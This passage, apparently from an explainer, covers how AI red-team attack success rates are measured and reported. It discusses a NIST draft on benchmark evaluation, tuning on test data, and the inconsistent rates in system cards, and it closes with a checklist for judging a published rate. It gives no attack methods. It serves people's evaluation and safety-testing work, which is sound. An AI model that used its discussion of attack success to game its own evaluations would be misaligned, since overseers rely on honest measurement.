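No official guidance yet covers these practices for red-teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, and NIST took comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Princeton University researchers who commented on it quote its introduction as focusing on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. In July, the International Network's guide still linked to the draft instead of a final version.

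That guide comes closest to the procedure described here. It calls tuning on the data used for final results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in measuring capabilities, and it treats registration as best practice. But it excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results from its scope. Beyer and colleagues propose a similar approach for safety benchmarks, with a small fixed set for development and the full set for headline claims. They worry that reviewers will start accepting results from the small set as good enough.

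Developers' system cards have no common format for attack success rates, as VentureBeat's comparison showed. Even when a card gives rates at several attempt counts, readers can't tell from those rates how many attacks the developer tried or how it chose which ones to report.

### What to look for in a published rate

- The raw counts, such as 19 out of 100, and an interval that allows for related requests and repeated attempts
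- The number of attacks, wordings and settings the team tried, with the scores of those that failed
- Whether the requests behind the rate are the ones the team used to choose the attack
- Every confirmation run, including any that failed
- The baseline on the same model, with the same judge and the same number of attempts per request
- The judge's error rates on responses to this particular attack
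- The model version and the dates of testing
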